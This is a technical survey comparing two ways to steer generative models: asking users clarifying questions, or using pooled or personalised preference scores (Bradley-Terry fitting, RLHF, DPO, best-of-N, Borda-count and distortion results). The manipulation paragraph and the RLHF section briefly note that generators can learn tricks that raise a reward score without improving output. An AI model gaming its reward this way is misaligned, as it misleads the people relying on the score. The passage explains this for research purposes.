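# Asking users what they want versus using population preference scores to steer generative models

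## Incomplete requests and two ways to fill the gaps

A generator is a model that produces images, text, code or other content from a request, usually a sentence or two of ordinary language. The request almost never describes the whole result. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) notes that the prompt "Make a photorealistic image of a robot relaxing under a tree" leaves open, among other things, the kind of tree, the colour of the robot and whether it is reading a book. The generator has to fill in all such details to produce an image.

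A user's intent is what they want from a particular request, including what they have not said. Developers have two main ways to work it out. They can learn from many people's judgments which outputs tend to please, then steer the generator towards those by training it, rewriting its prompt or selecting among its outputs. Or they can build a system that asks the user.

### Why requests leave things out

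Users omit some details because they care little or not at all about them. A user may slightly prefer an oak but not think it worth typing. Park and colleagues compare the generator to a decompression program that expands a short description by guessing, and they argue that a user can rationally accept a slightly worse email if it takes far less work. Specifying everything would also defeat the purpose of using a generator. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a prompt specifying every object, shadow and texture might have to be nearly as detailed as the pixels themselves.

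Other details do matter to the user, but stating them is tedious, or they seem too obvious to mention. Pranav M R and colleagues showed 76 people reference images and asked them to write prompts that would reproduce each one while it stayed on screen. The median first prompt was 74 words long, yet the prompts left out enough that a better questioner still brought the final image closer to the original. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, describes how everyday users of the image generator Midjourney start with much shorter prompts and add detail with each attempt, so that "a cat" becomes a fluffy orange tabby under studio lights.

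People also recognise some of their wishes only when they see examples. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary hiker who asks for an app icon and settles on a mountain once the system shows her mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. Showing such a user pictures helps more than asking her to write a longer prompt.

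### The robot under each approach

Developers train a reward model on human judgments to give each output a numerical score. If they pool many people's judgments and apply the resulting model identically to every user, its score is a population preference score. Suppose a system generates twenty images of robots for the request, scores each one and shows the user the one with the highest score. If the raters mostly liked gleaming humanoids in evening light, every user gets that kind of image, including the user who pictured a rusty farm machine slumped against a willow with a paperback.

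The majority guess is often a good one. In an example from Park and colleagues, a flag beside the Eiffel Tower is presumably French, and nobody wants to be asked about it. The majority guess works less well when users' tastes differ. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives an example from text. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training on the average produces direct answers, which don't suit the 40%. A user in the minority on tone, length and formality gets the wrong default on all three. Park and colleagues add that outputs become more alike in the very respects users leave open.

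Interactive elicitation means finding out what a user wants by asking questions or offering choices, then acting on the answers. For the robot, the system might ask whether the machine is new or worn, then show four trees. A user who had the willow in mind gets it after a few clicks. Questions also reveal when users mean different things by the same words. Pranav M R and colleagues quote a 1995 dialogue in which Arthur's "city scene" has skyscrapers and smog, while Beth's has landscaped greenery and strolling crowds. Steering by a population score would give both of them the city that raters preferred.

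### Whose judgments, and when

Systems differ in whose judgments they use and when they collect them. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3 are population reward models for images, and their developers gathered the judgments long before any given request. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) object in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* that generators tuned this way "optimize for the crowd, not the individual". Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built a Google DeepMind prototype, described in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, that instead asks the user about the image they want, after receiving the prompt and before producing the final image.

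Midjourney has moved from community preferences towards individual ones, but it still infers them from past judgments instead of asking about the current request. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the company said that its algorithms had been filling the gaps in prompts with preferences that generally reflected those of its whole community. In June 2024 it added personal profiles, which draw on a user's own ratings and likes. The Decoder reported that users needed 200 of these to start; Midjourney later lowered the requirement to 40, with a profile "fairly stable" by 200. Its April 2025 model made personalisation the default, and the announcement, *V7 Alpha*, put the set-up time at about five minutes. Because the ratings and likes concern other images and predate the request, a profile can capture a liking for muted colours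 but not the fact that today's robot is for a child's birthday card.

A personalised reward model bases its score partly on information about the individual user. Maerten and colleagues trained one on about 70,000 ratings of AI-generated images by some 200 people, along with older data on artworks and photographs. For a new user, the model takes a small set of images that person has rated, finds the most similar people in the training data and combines what it learned about them, so most of the information still comes from other people.

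Population data can also guide the questions a system asks. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers text answers to medical, mathematical and everyday problems. The system learns from many complete preference profiles which preferences go together (people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too). It then asks a new user five questions and predicts their other preferences.

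| System | Whose judgments | When collected |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv3 | Many raters, pooled | Before the request |
| Maerten and colleagues' reward model | Many raters, plus a few ratings from the user | Before the request |
| Midjourney profile | The user's ratings, on top of a shared model | Before the request |
| Bose and colleagues' questioner | Many people's profiles, plus the user's answers | Profiles before, answers after |
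| Hahn and colleagues' prototype | The user's answers | After the request |

Even the last row depends partly on other people. A language model generates the prototype's questions and suggested answers, and it learned from its training data what a breakfast or a robot is likely to look like.

### Utility, choices and beliefs

Utility is a number for how well an output suits a user. Pranav M R and colleagues make it concrete by breaking an intent into details. Each detail $i$ has a weight $w_i$ for its importance and a check $\chi_i(y)$, which equals 1 if output $y$ satisfies the detail and 0 if it does not:

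$$U(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\chi_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the user cares that the robot is reading (weight 1), that it looks worn (0.8) and that the tree is a willow (0.2). A worn robot reading under an oak has utility 1.8/2.0, or 0.9, while a shiny robot asleep under a willow has utility 0.2/2.0, or 0.1. The sum ignores interactions between details, which is a real simplification for pictures.

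Putting a number on an image is hard, and saying which of two images is better is much easier. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links the two. If outputs A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, and this is the usual basis for training on pooled comparisons. Pooling makes the scores ambiguous, though. A lead of about 0.4 predicts that A wins 60% of the time, which fits both a population in which every rater picks A six times in ten and one in which 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B. Showing everyone A does little harm in the first population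 but fails two users in five in the second.

A system that asks questions also has to keep track of what it does not yet know. The standard device is a belief, meaning a probability for each intent the user might have. After an answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each intent by the probability of that answer under that intent, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a paper on using language models to supply the starting belief, writes this as

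$$p(\beta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \beta)\,p(\beta)$$

where $\beta$ stands for the user's preferences and $D$ for their choices so far. Before the first choice there is only the prior $p(\beta)$, and population data can supply it.

Suppose 70% of users who ask for a robot want a sleek one and 30% want a rusty one. The system shows one of each, and the user picks the rusty robot. If the kind a user wants scores 2 higher than the other, users who want a rusty robot pick it 88% of the time, and users who want a sleek one pick the rusty one 12% of the time. The choice therefore raises the probability that this user wants a rusty robot from 30% to 76%, and a second choice of the same kind raises it to 96%. One click leaves some doubt because people can misclick or prefer a picture for its background.

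Bose and colleagues apply Bayes' rule directly, so an answer about one preference shifts the predictions for all the others. The image systems use shortcuts instead. In Hahn and colleagues' prototype, the belief is a graph of objects and attributes with probabilities. For one breakfast prompt, the graph included a 35% chance of a fork and a 9% chance that the cuisine is American. After each answer, the system adds the new information to the prompt and rebuilds the graph. Wen and colleagues keep a user-editable list of settled features and have a language model generate complete intents that fit it. Their method treats a selected option as final and doesn't account for misclicks.

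### Simulated users

Testing a questioner on real people is slow, and nobody knows their true intent. Much of the research therefore relies on simulated users, which are language models that receive a hidden intent and answer questions in place of a person. Hahn and colleagues start from a target image, reduce it to a short, vague prompt and let the simulated user answer from the image. Pranav M R and colleagues start from a very detailed caption, withhold up to fifteen details and rewrite the rest as a natural request. They give their simulated user the full caption but instruct it to answer only what the assistant asks. They can then count how many of the withheld details the assistant recovered.

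The main weakness is that simulated users are too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which gave complete information early and rarely pushed back. Only 1% of GPT-4o's simulated turns were short, compared with 29% of human turns. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found markers of politeness in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human ones.

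The flaw can carry over into training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model playing the user and another with a simulator fitted to real chat messages, then tested both with 283 people. The assistant trained with the role-playing model did no better than the untrained assistant, winning 51% of comparisons, while the one trained with the fitted simulator won 58%. On a separate benchmark, the gap between the two trained assistants was widest in creative writing and insignificant in mathematics and coding.

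Some evidence supports using simulated users. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulators with detailed user profiles agree closely with human judgments in mathematics tutoring and document writing, and the assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues trained on simulated users did improve results for real ones. Still, a simulated user who always answers and has a fixed picture in mind from the start probably makes asking look better than it is.

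### What to compare

The first criterion is specification accuracy, which is how closely the system's estimate of the intent, and the resulting output, match what the user wants. Researchers measure it by the share of hidden details recovered, by similarity to a reference image, or by users' own ratings. These measures can disagree, and Pranav M R and colleagues concede that similarity to a reference does not show that anyone is satisfied.

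User burden is the time, reading, writing and mental effort that an interaction requires. The number of questions is a poor measure of it, since one question may take a click to answer and another a paragraph. Rating images in advance and retyping a prompt after a bad guess are also burdens, though the effort of rating is spread over later requests. Park and colleagues' model of when to ask subtracts a penalty for each question from the user's utility.

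Manipulation, the remaining criterion, is influence that makes a system serve someone else's aims, or that changes a user's stated wishes by means the user would reject. Both approaches allow it. A generator can learn tricks that raise a score without improving the picture, and an assistant that asks which brand of headphones the robot is wearing assumes that the robot wears headphones.

Accuracy about intent is also separate from general quality. A malformed hand in a portrait is not a misunderstanding of what the user wanted, and no question would have prevented it. Pooled judgments work well for such defects because nearly everyone dislikes them. A better generator may also remove them altogether, and Midjourney reported more coherent hands and bodies in V7. Some studies try to separate intent from quality. Maerten and colleagues collected ratings only on images from recent generators,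 to limit visual artefacts. Wen and colleagues warn against reading much into their gains on tickets and sculptures, because the generator had trouble producing legible text and accurate geometry regardless of the user's answers. Some cases could be either kind of error. A three-fingered hand is a defect in a portrait, but the user may have wanted a three-fingered gripper on the robot, so a question would help there.

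## Learning one preference score from many people

A population preference score depends only on the prompt and the output. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) writes it as $S_{p,I} = \phi(p, I)$ for a prompt $p$ and an image $I$. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) observe in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that most systems for training language models on human feedback still rely on a single reward model of this kind. Developers collect comparisons, fit a model to them and use its scores to steer a generator.

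### Collecting the comparisons

HPSv3, the third version of the Human Preference Score, is a well-documented example for images. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons among 1.08 million images. Most of the images come from generators, including about 330,000 that Midjourney users made. About 58,000 are real photographs, which give the model examples of very high quality.

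For most of the new data, paid annotators saw two images for the same prompt and picked one. To qualify, they had to match the choices of a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The instructions, reproduced in the supplement to *HPSv3*, asked them to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, and warned them not to judge only by how well the image matched the text. So the resulting score measures general appeal as well as fidelity to the prompt.

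Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and only pairs with a confidence level above 95% went into training. A pair that split annotators 60 to 40, for example, would be excluded. This filter makes the labels reliable but removes the pairs on which tastes differ most. The final training mix of about 1.5 million pairs is less strict because it includes 500,000 choices that individual users made on Midjourney and on Pick-a-Pic, a website where people compare images for their own prompts.

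### Fitting the score

To fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the comparisons, developers adjust the reward model's parameters to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the output the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If the model scores the chosen image 1 higher, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores the chosen image 1 lower, the pair adds 1.31, so training pushes harder on the pairs the model gets wrong. Only differences enter the formula, which means that a score of 10 has no meaning except in comparison with other scores.

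In HPSv3, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL reads the image and prompt together, and a small network on top turns its internal representation into a score. To reduce the effect of inconsistent labels, Ma and colleagues departed from the standard recipe by having this network output a mean and a spread for each image, with a loss that averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both images' spreads. This raised accuracy on HPSv3's own test set from 76.3% to 76.9%. The choice of underlying model mattered far more, since accuracy was only 63.5% with CLIP, the older image-text model behind several earlier scores.

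Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which the score ranks the image people preferred above the other one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Score | Comparisons collected | Accuracy on HPSv3's test set |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | 137,000 | 58.6% |
| HPS (2023) | 25,000 | 63.8% |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,000 | 65.3% |
| PickScore (2023) | 584,000 | 65.6% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million | 76.9% |
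| HPSv3++ (2026) | 212,000 new ones | 86.7% |

The table somewhat overstates the newer scores' advantage, because the 2023 models were not trained on images from recent generators. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv3 leads ImageReward by only 66.8% to 65.1%.

HPSv3 has since become outdated in the same way. Its successor, *HPSv3++* (2026), adds comparisons among images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, with separate judgments for beauty and for fidelity to the prompt. It also adjusts its scoring to the generator's ability and to how far training has progressed. When 12 people compared images from two copies of Qwen-Image, one trained with HPSv3 and the other with HPSv3++, they preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, though, HPSv3++ reached only 70.5% accuracy, the same as PickScore in 2023. This is an early sign that a better shared score does not necessarily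 predict individual users' choices better.

The largest collection comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare images from two anonymous generators and vote for one. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about five million of these votes, covering more than 100 generators.

### Four ways to steer with the score

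The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N selection, which leaves the generator unchanged and picks the top-scoring image out of $N$. Picking the top-scoring robot out of twenty was an example with $N = 20$. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 images is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.9 above and the best of 100 is 2.5 above. Each further gain requires many more images, and the system must generate a new set for every request.

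In an elaborate version by Ma and colleagues, the system tries four generators on the prompt and keeps the one whose images score highest on average. It then generates a batch, blends noise into the top image and starts the next batch from the result. The average score rose from 11.6 to 12.8 over four rounds, and a fifth round added nothing. In a human evaluation on 100 images, selecting with HPSv3 beat selecting with ImageReward 87% of the time.

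Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, so that a single output already tends to score well. Together with the fitting of the reward model, it makes up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual recipe for chatbots, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out stage by stage. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

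where $\pi$ is the generator in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the original. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new mix of outputs has moved from the old one, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, training would drive the generator towards whatever scores highest, including strange outputs that the reward model misjudges because no rater ever saw anything like them. The objective has an exact solution:

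$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

The ideal generator multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score, and the growth is steeper when $\lambda$ is smaller.

Nobody can compute this solution directly for images, so training approaches it gradually. The supplement to *HPSv3* applies a method called DanceGRPO to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. DanceGRPO produces several images for a prompt, scores them, and then makes the denoising steps behind the above-average images more likely and the steps behind the others less likely. After 300 rounds, the generator trained with HPSv3 produced more natural colours and fewer distortions than versions trained with the older scores. The process takes a lot of computation. *SPROUT*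 (2026), a paper on choosing training prompts efficiently, reports that producing and scoring the images takes up more than half of each round, and that doubling the number of prompts doubles the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution above expresses the score in terms of the generator:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

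The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\sum \log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training on this loss raises the probability of chosen outputs relative to rejected ones, measured against the original generator. A population preference score is still present, but only implicitly, in the ratio between the new and old probabilities. A variant called Diffusion-DPO adapts the method to image generators, for which the exact probability of an image is hard to calculate.

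Automatic prompt rewriting steers a generator by using a language model to expand the user's request, so "a robot relaxing under a tree" might become a paragraph that specifies an oak, a brushed-steel body and evening light. Image generators learn from long, descriptive captions and do best with prompts that resemble them. *POET* (2025) trains such a rewriter with repeated rounds of DPO, using preferences from a multimodal language model that judges the results instead of directly from human votes. The rewriter also has to suit its generator. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image system, explains that the same prompt produces different defaults because developers tune some generators towards photographs and others towards illustration. Of the four methods, only rewriting puts the guesses about what the user wants into words, which the user could read and correct if the system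 displayed them.

### What pooling computes when people differ

Suppose 60% of users prefer output A to output B by 2 units, and the other 40% prefer B by 6. If each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, members of the majority pick A 88% of the time and members of the minority pick it about 0.25% of the time. Across the population,

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.53$$

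The fitted scores reproduce this figure by placing A 0.12 above B, so the system favours A. But average utility is 1.2 units higher with B, because the minority's gain adds $0.4 \times 6 = 2.4$ units to the average and the majority's loss subtracts $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens as preferences grow stronger. Raising a preference from 2 units to 6 increases the chance of choosing the favourite only from 88% to 99.75%. Strength does affect the score when preferences are weak enough that people's choices vary. If the majority had preferred A by just half a unit, A would have won only 37% of comparisons and the fitted score would have been higher for B.

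How much the minority loses then depends on the steering. Best-of-N selection between these two outputs always shows A, however small its lead. Under reinforcement learning, if the original generator produced A and B equally often, a $\lambda$ of 1 gives A 53% of the time, matching the vote. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives A about three-quarters of the time, and a $\lambda$ of 0.02 gives it more than 99% of the time, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

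The example assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same to everyone, which is disputable. The Bradley-Terry model measures utility by how consistently a person chooses, so someone who always picks the bluer picture counts as having an intense preference, even if they care little about it. Someone who rejects all comparisons of preference strength between people may think A is the right choice, because more people want it.

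### Pooled fitting as a Borda count

With three or more options, pooled fitting can also depart from what the majority wants. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. The rater's identity is the obvious case, and a rater's passing mood or the criterion they had in mind also qualifies. They proved that the fitted scores put the options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. In their version, the Borda count of option $a$ is its average probability of winning against the options in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

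$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model free to give each option any score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequences with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a colour gets one point for each rival it beats on each person's list, red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people like blue best. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these votes predict that red will beat blue 58% of the time, although blue actually wins 60% of the time. Red leads because it beats green on every list. Without green, blue would win, so the outcome depends partly on which outputs the developers happened to show. *Open Problems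 in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to added options among the known weaknesses of the Borda count. It also suggests that the rule's tendency to favour widely acceptable options helps explain why some models feel like "the safe average".

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified conditions under which scores fitted to pooled preferences rank options by average utility. The conditions concern each person's deviation, which is their utility for an option minus the population's average for that option. The ranking is correct if these deviations follow the same distribution for every option, are independent between options and satisfy a mild condition on their spread. These conditions roughly hold when raters share a standard and differ only through inattention or mood.

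The pooled score fails when one option matters a great deal to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so answers that mention it get a lower pooled score. The well-off majority gains slightly, while the students who need the grant lose a great deal. If users had rated the usefulness of each answer numerically, ordinary regression would have recovered the average and kept the information in. But the researchers proved that any deterministic algorithm that uses only comparisons will rank average utilities wrongly for some population, even with unlimited data. They add that using an average has its own dangers, because it gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences.

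Real reward models do not meet the assumptions exactly. They cannot give each output an arbitrary score, because the same parameters score every output. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Ge and colleagues, examined scores that are a linear function of an output's features. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates their theorem, standard fitting can then rank one option above another even when every voter prefers the second. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites two proofs with more favourable results. One shows that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. The other shows that reweighting the loss restores both majority rule and respect for unanimous preferences in the linear case.

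### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify the loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any generator could achieve to the average utility of the generator the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average utility that was possible.

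Their model considers one prompt with a fixed set of possible outputs. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each output and chooses by a Bradley-Terry formula in which a number $\beta$ multiplies the difference in utility, so a large $\beta$ means that people choose consistently. The number of users goes to infinity. If each of them contributes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

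$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible outputs. The proof constructs a population in which a small minority loves one output and cares for nothing else, while everyone else slightly prefers all the alternatives. With the right group sizes, every output wins exactly half its comparisons. The data then look like coin flips, and no algorithm can tell which output the minority loves.

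If people pick their least favourite output over their favourite 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider reasonable for a worst case. One method, Nash learning from human feedback, attains this limit. Instead of using scores, it looks for a generator that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to image generators.

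RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this model, do worse. With no limit on how far the generator may move from the original, their distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 in the 1% case. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in $\beta$. This happens when raters mostly compared two outputs with a third and seldom with each other. The fit is then less accurate on the rare pair and misranks it, and if the limit keeps the generator away from the third output, only the two misranked outputs remain. If developers select the pairs in a correlated way instead of drawing the two outputs independently, the distortion has no upper bound.

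These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. The 60/40 example has $\beta = 6$ when its utilities are rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. If each user's less-preferred output is worth 0, A averages 0.2 and B averages 0.4, so always showing A has a distortion of 2, compared with a limit of 3.0. Nash learning would not help here, because A wins 53% of the comparisons.

Better results need more information than one anonymous choice per user. Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to decide, since response times carry information about how strong a preference is. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove that one trained model can meet the same guarantee within every group at once if the system knows which groups each user belongs to. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one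 simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. However, a system whose output depends on the user's group no longer treats every user identically.

### The case for a common score

The most practical argument for a common score is that users don't have to answer any questions. Other people have already made the comparisons, and the same votes can be used for every later request, including those from users who would leave if questioned. More votes also improve the results. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2, an open image generator, with reward models fitted to different amounts of Arena data. An automated judge preferred the trained generator to the original 53.7% of the time when the reward model was fitted to 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

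Pooling also averages out careless ratings. If there is a right answer and each rater independently finds it 70% of the time, the majority of 9 raters is right 90% of the time and the majority of 19 is right 97% of the time. When a single user answers a single question, there are no other ratings to offset a misclick. The calculation assumes that a right answer exists, which is realistic for flaws such as melted faces, impossible shadows and six-fingered hands. The annotators for HPSv3++ judged such flaws as part of aesthetics, which included anatomy, facial clarity and the realism of textures. The model predicts their judgments of fidelity to the prompt 88.1% of the time and of aesthetics 79.1% of the time. One plausible reason for the gap is that people agree less about beauty than about whether the requested objects are there.

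After training with the full recipe of Ban and colleagues, FLUX.2 gained 69 points on Arena's rating scale in live blind votes, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct contests against the original. This is good evidence that pooled judgments can improve results for visitors as a group. We can learn little from it about which visitors got worse results, because the rating scale also pools votes with a Bradley-Terry fit, and Gölz and colleagues show that such leaderboards inherit the distortion of RLHF.

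The common score was also not enough. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on the preference score alone, the automated judge preferred the result to the original only 50.7% of the time. The larger gains required checklists that tested whether the image contained what the user had requested. A language model derived these from each prompt. For prompts that seemed to call for literal execution, a further checklist penalised unrequested additions. For example, a woman or some flowers might suit a request for a country road in an Impressionist style, but not a request for a minimalist image. A classifier predicted from the prompt alone whether the user's intent was strict, neutral or open, and it matched human labels 77.8% of the time. Ban and colleagues also removed underspecified one-line prompts from the training set, so the generator was not trained directly on the requests that leave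 the most to guess.

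## Fitting the score to one person from ratings and choices

A reward model can take information about the user, $u$, as an additional input. Its score then becomes $r(x, y, u)$ instead of $r(x, y)$, and two people can get opposite rankings of the same pair of images. The Bradley-Terry loss still applies if the data include who made each choice. The harder problem is finding a description of each user that can be determined from a few ratings or choices.

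### Representing a user

Many systems describe each user by a vector, a list of numbers that the model learns from that user's choices. Users who choose alike get similar vectors. A model that only stores one vector per rater has none for a new user, so Dang, Singh and colleagues, in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, compute the vector from examples. They give a vision-language model four pairs of images along with the user's choice in each pair, and use its internal representation as the vector. Extra layers in the image generator Stable Cascade take this vector as input along with the prompt. Dang and colleagues trained those layers with DPO on the choices of about 5,000 Pick-a-Pic users.

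The vectors distinguish people. A classifier choosing among 300 users had the right one in its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the personalised generator to the original Stable Cascade 76% of the time. That figure probably overstates the value of personalisation, because training on pooled choices would also have improved on the original.

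Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, in *PIPE*, instead treat each user as a blend of $K$ base types:

$$r(x,y,u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y)$$

Each type's score $r_k$ comes from the population, so only the weights $\lambda_{u,k}$ have to be fitted to the user. This is a logistic regression with $K$ unknowns, which needs much less data than training a new reward model. Suppose one type scores image A 2 points above image B and another scores it 1 point below. A user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has a weighted score difference of $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$ and picks A 44% of the time. Ryu and colleagues report that their images beat those from Dang and colleagues' method 63.2% of the time.

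Types can also express uncertainty about a user who belongs to just one of them. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* identifies types with expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating each rater's probable type and refitting the types' preferences to match. The fitted types then serve as a prior for new users, which Bayes' rule updates as it did with the sleek and rusty robots. Suppose 70% of users have minimal taste and 30% have ornate taste. Offered one image of each kind, the first group picks the ornate image with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8. After two ornate choices, the probability that the user has ornate taste is

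$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8^2}{0.3 \times 0.8^2 + 0.7 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.192}{0.220} \approx 0.87$$

The first choice alone raises the probability that the user is the ornate type from 30% to 63%, and the second raises it to 87%. If the second choice had gone the other way, the two would have cancelled out and left the probability at 30%. The system can now score images by weighting the ornate type's score by 0.87 and the minimal type's by 0.13. The calculation assumes that the two choices are independent once we know the user's taste. If the ornate image was better drawn both times, the true probability is lower.

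### Placing past choices in context

A model can also read a user's past choices directly, with no weights to fit. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) introduces PIGReward, in which a vision-language model first writes an explanation of each past choice. A second model uses these explanations to write criteria for the user, scores two new images on each criterion and adds up the results. Unlike a vector, the explanations could be read and corrected by the user. However, the explanations are still guesses, because the user never said why they preferred an image.

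Lee and colleagues also collected rankings from people who each saw 5 to 15 sets of four images, with each set based on one loosely worded prompt. On the resulting 75 records, the population scores PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward predicted people's preferences correctly only 36% to 52% of the time. Accuracy was low partly because the researchers had removed sets on which people seemed likely to agree.

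Sun and colleagues studied the limits of in-context learning in a mathematical model. A user's score is a weighted sum of known features, and a transformer with one simplified attention layer predicts the user's next choice from earlier ones. They prove that for some populations, the predictions for certain users stay wrong no matter how many choices those users make. This happens because the layer averages the choices and multiplies the average by a matrix fixed in training, but the average does not grow in proportion to the strength of the preference.

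For example, suppose the two options always differ by one unit on a single feature, and each choice is coded as 1 if the user picks the option with more of that feature and −1 otherwise. The choices of a user whose weight on the feature is 1 average 0.46, and those of a user whose weight is 4 average 0.96. Multiplying both averages by the factor that recovers the first user's weight gives the second user a weight of only 2.1 instead of 4. Response times, which the researchers also want to record, would supply the missing information about how strong each preference is.

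Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to new people from binary choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", which goes further than their proof. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover either weight given enough choices from one user, so the bias comes from the simplified transformer. For real users, the shortage of choices is likely to matter more than this bias.

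### PAMELA

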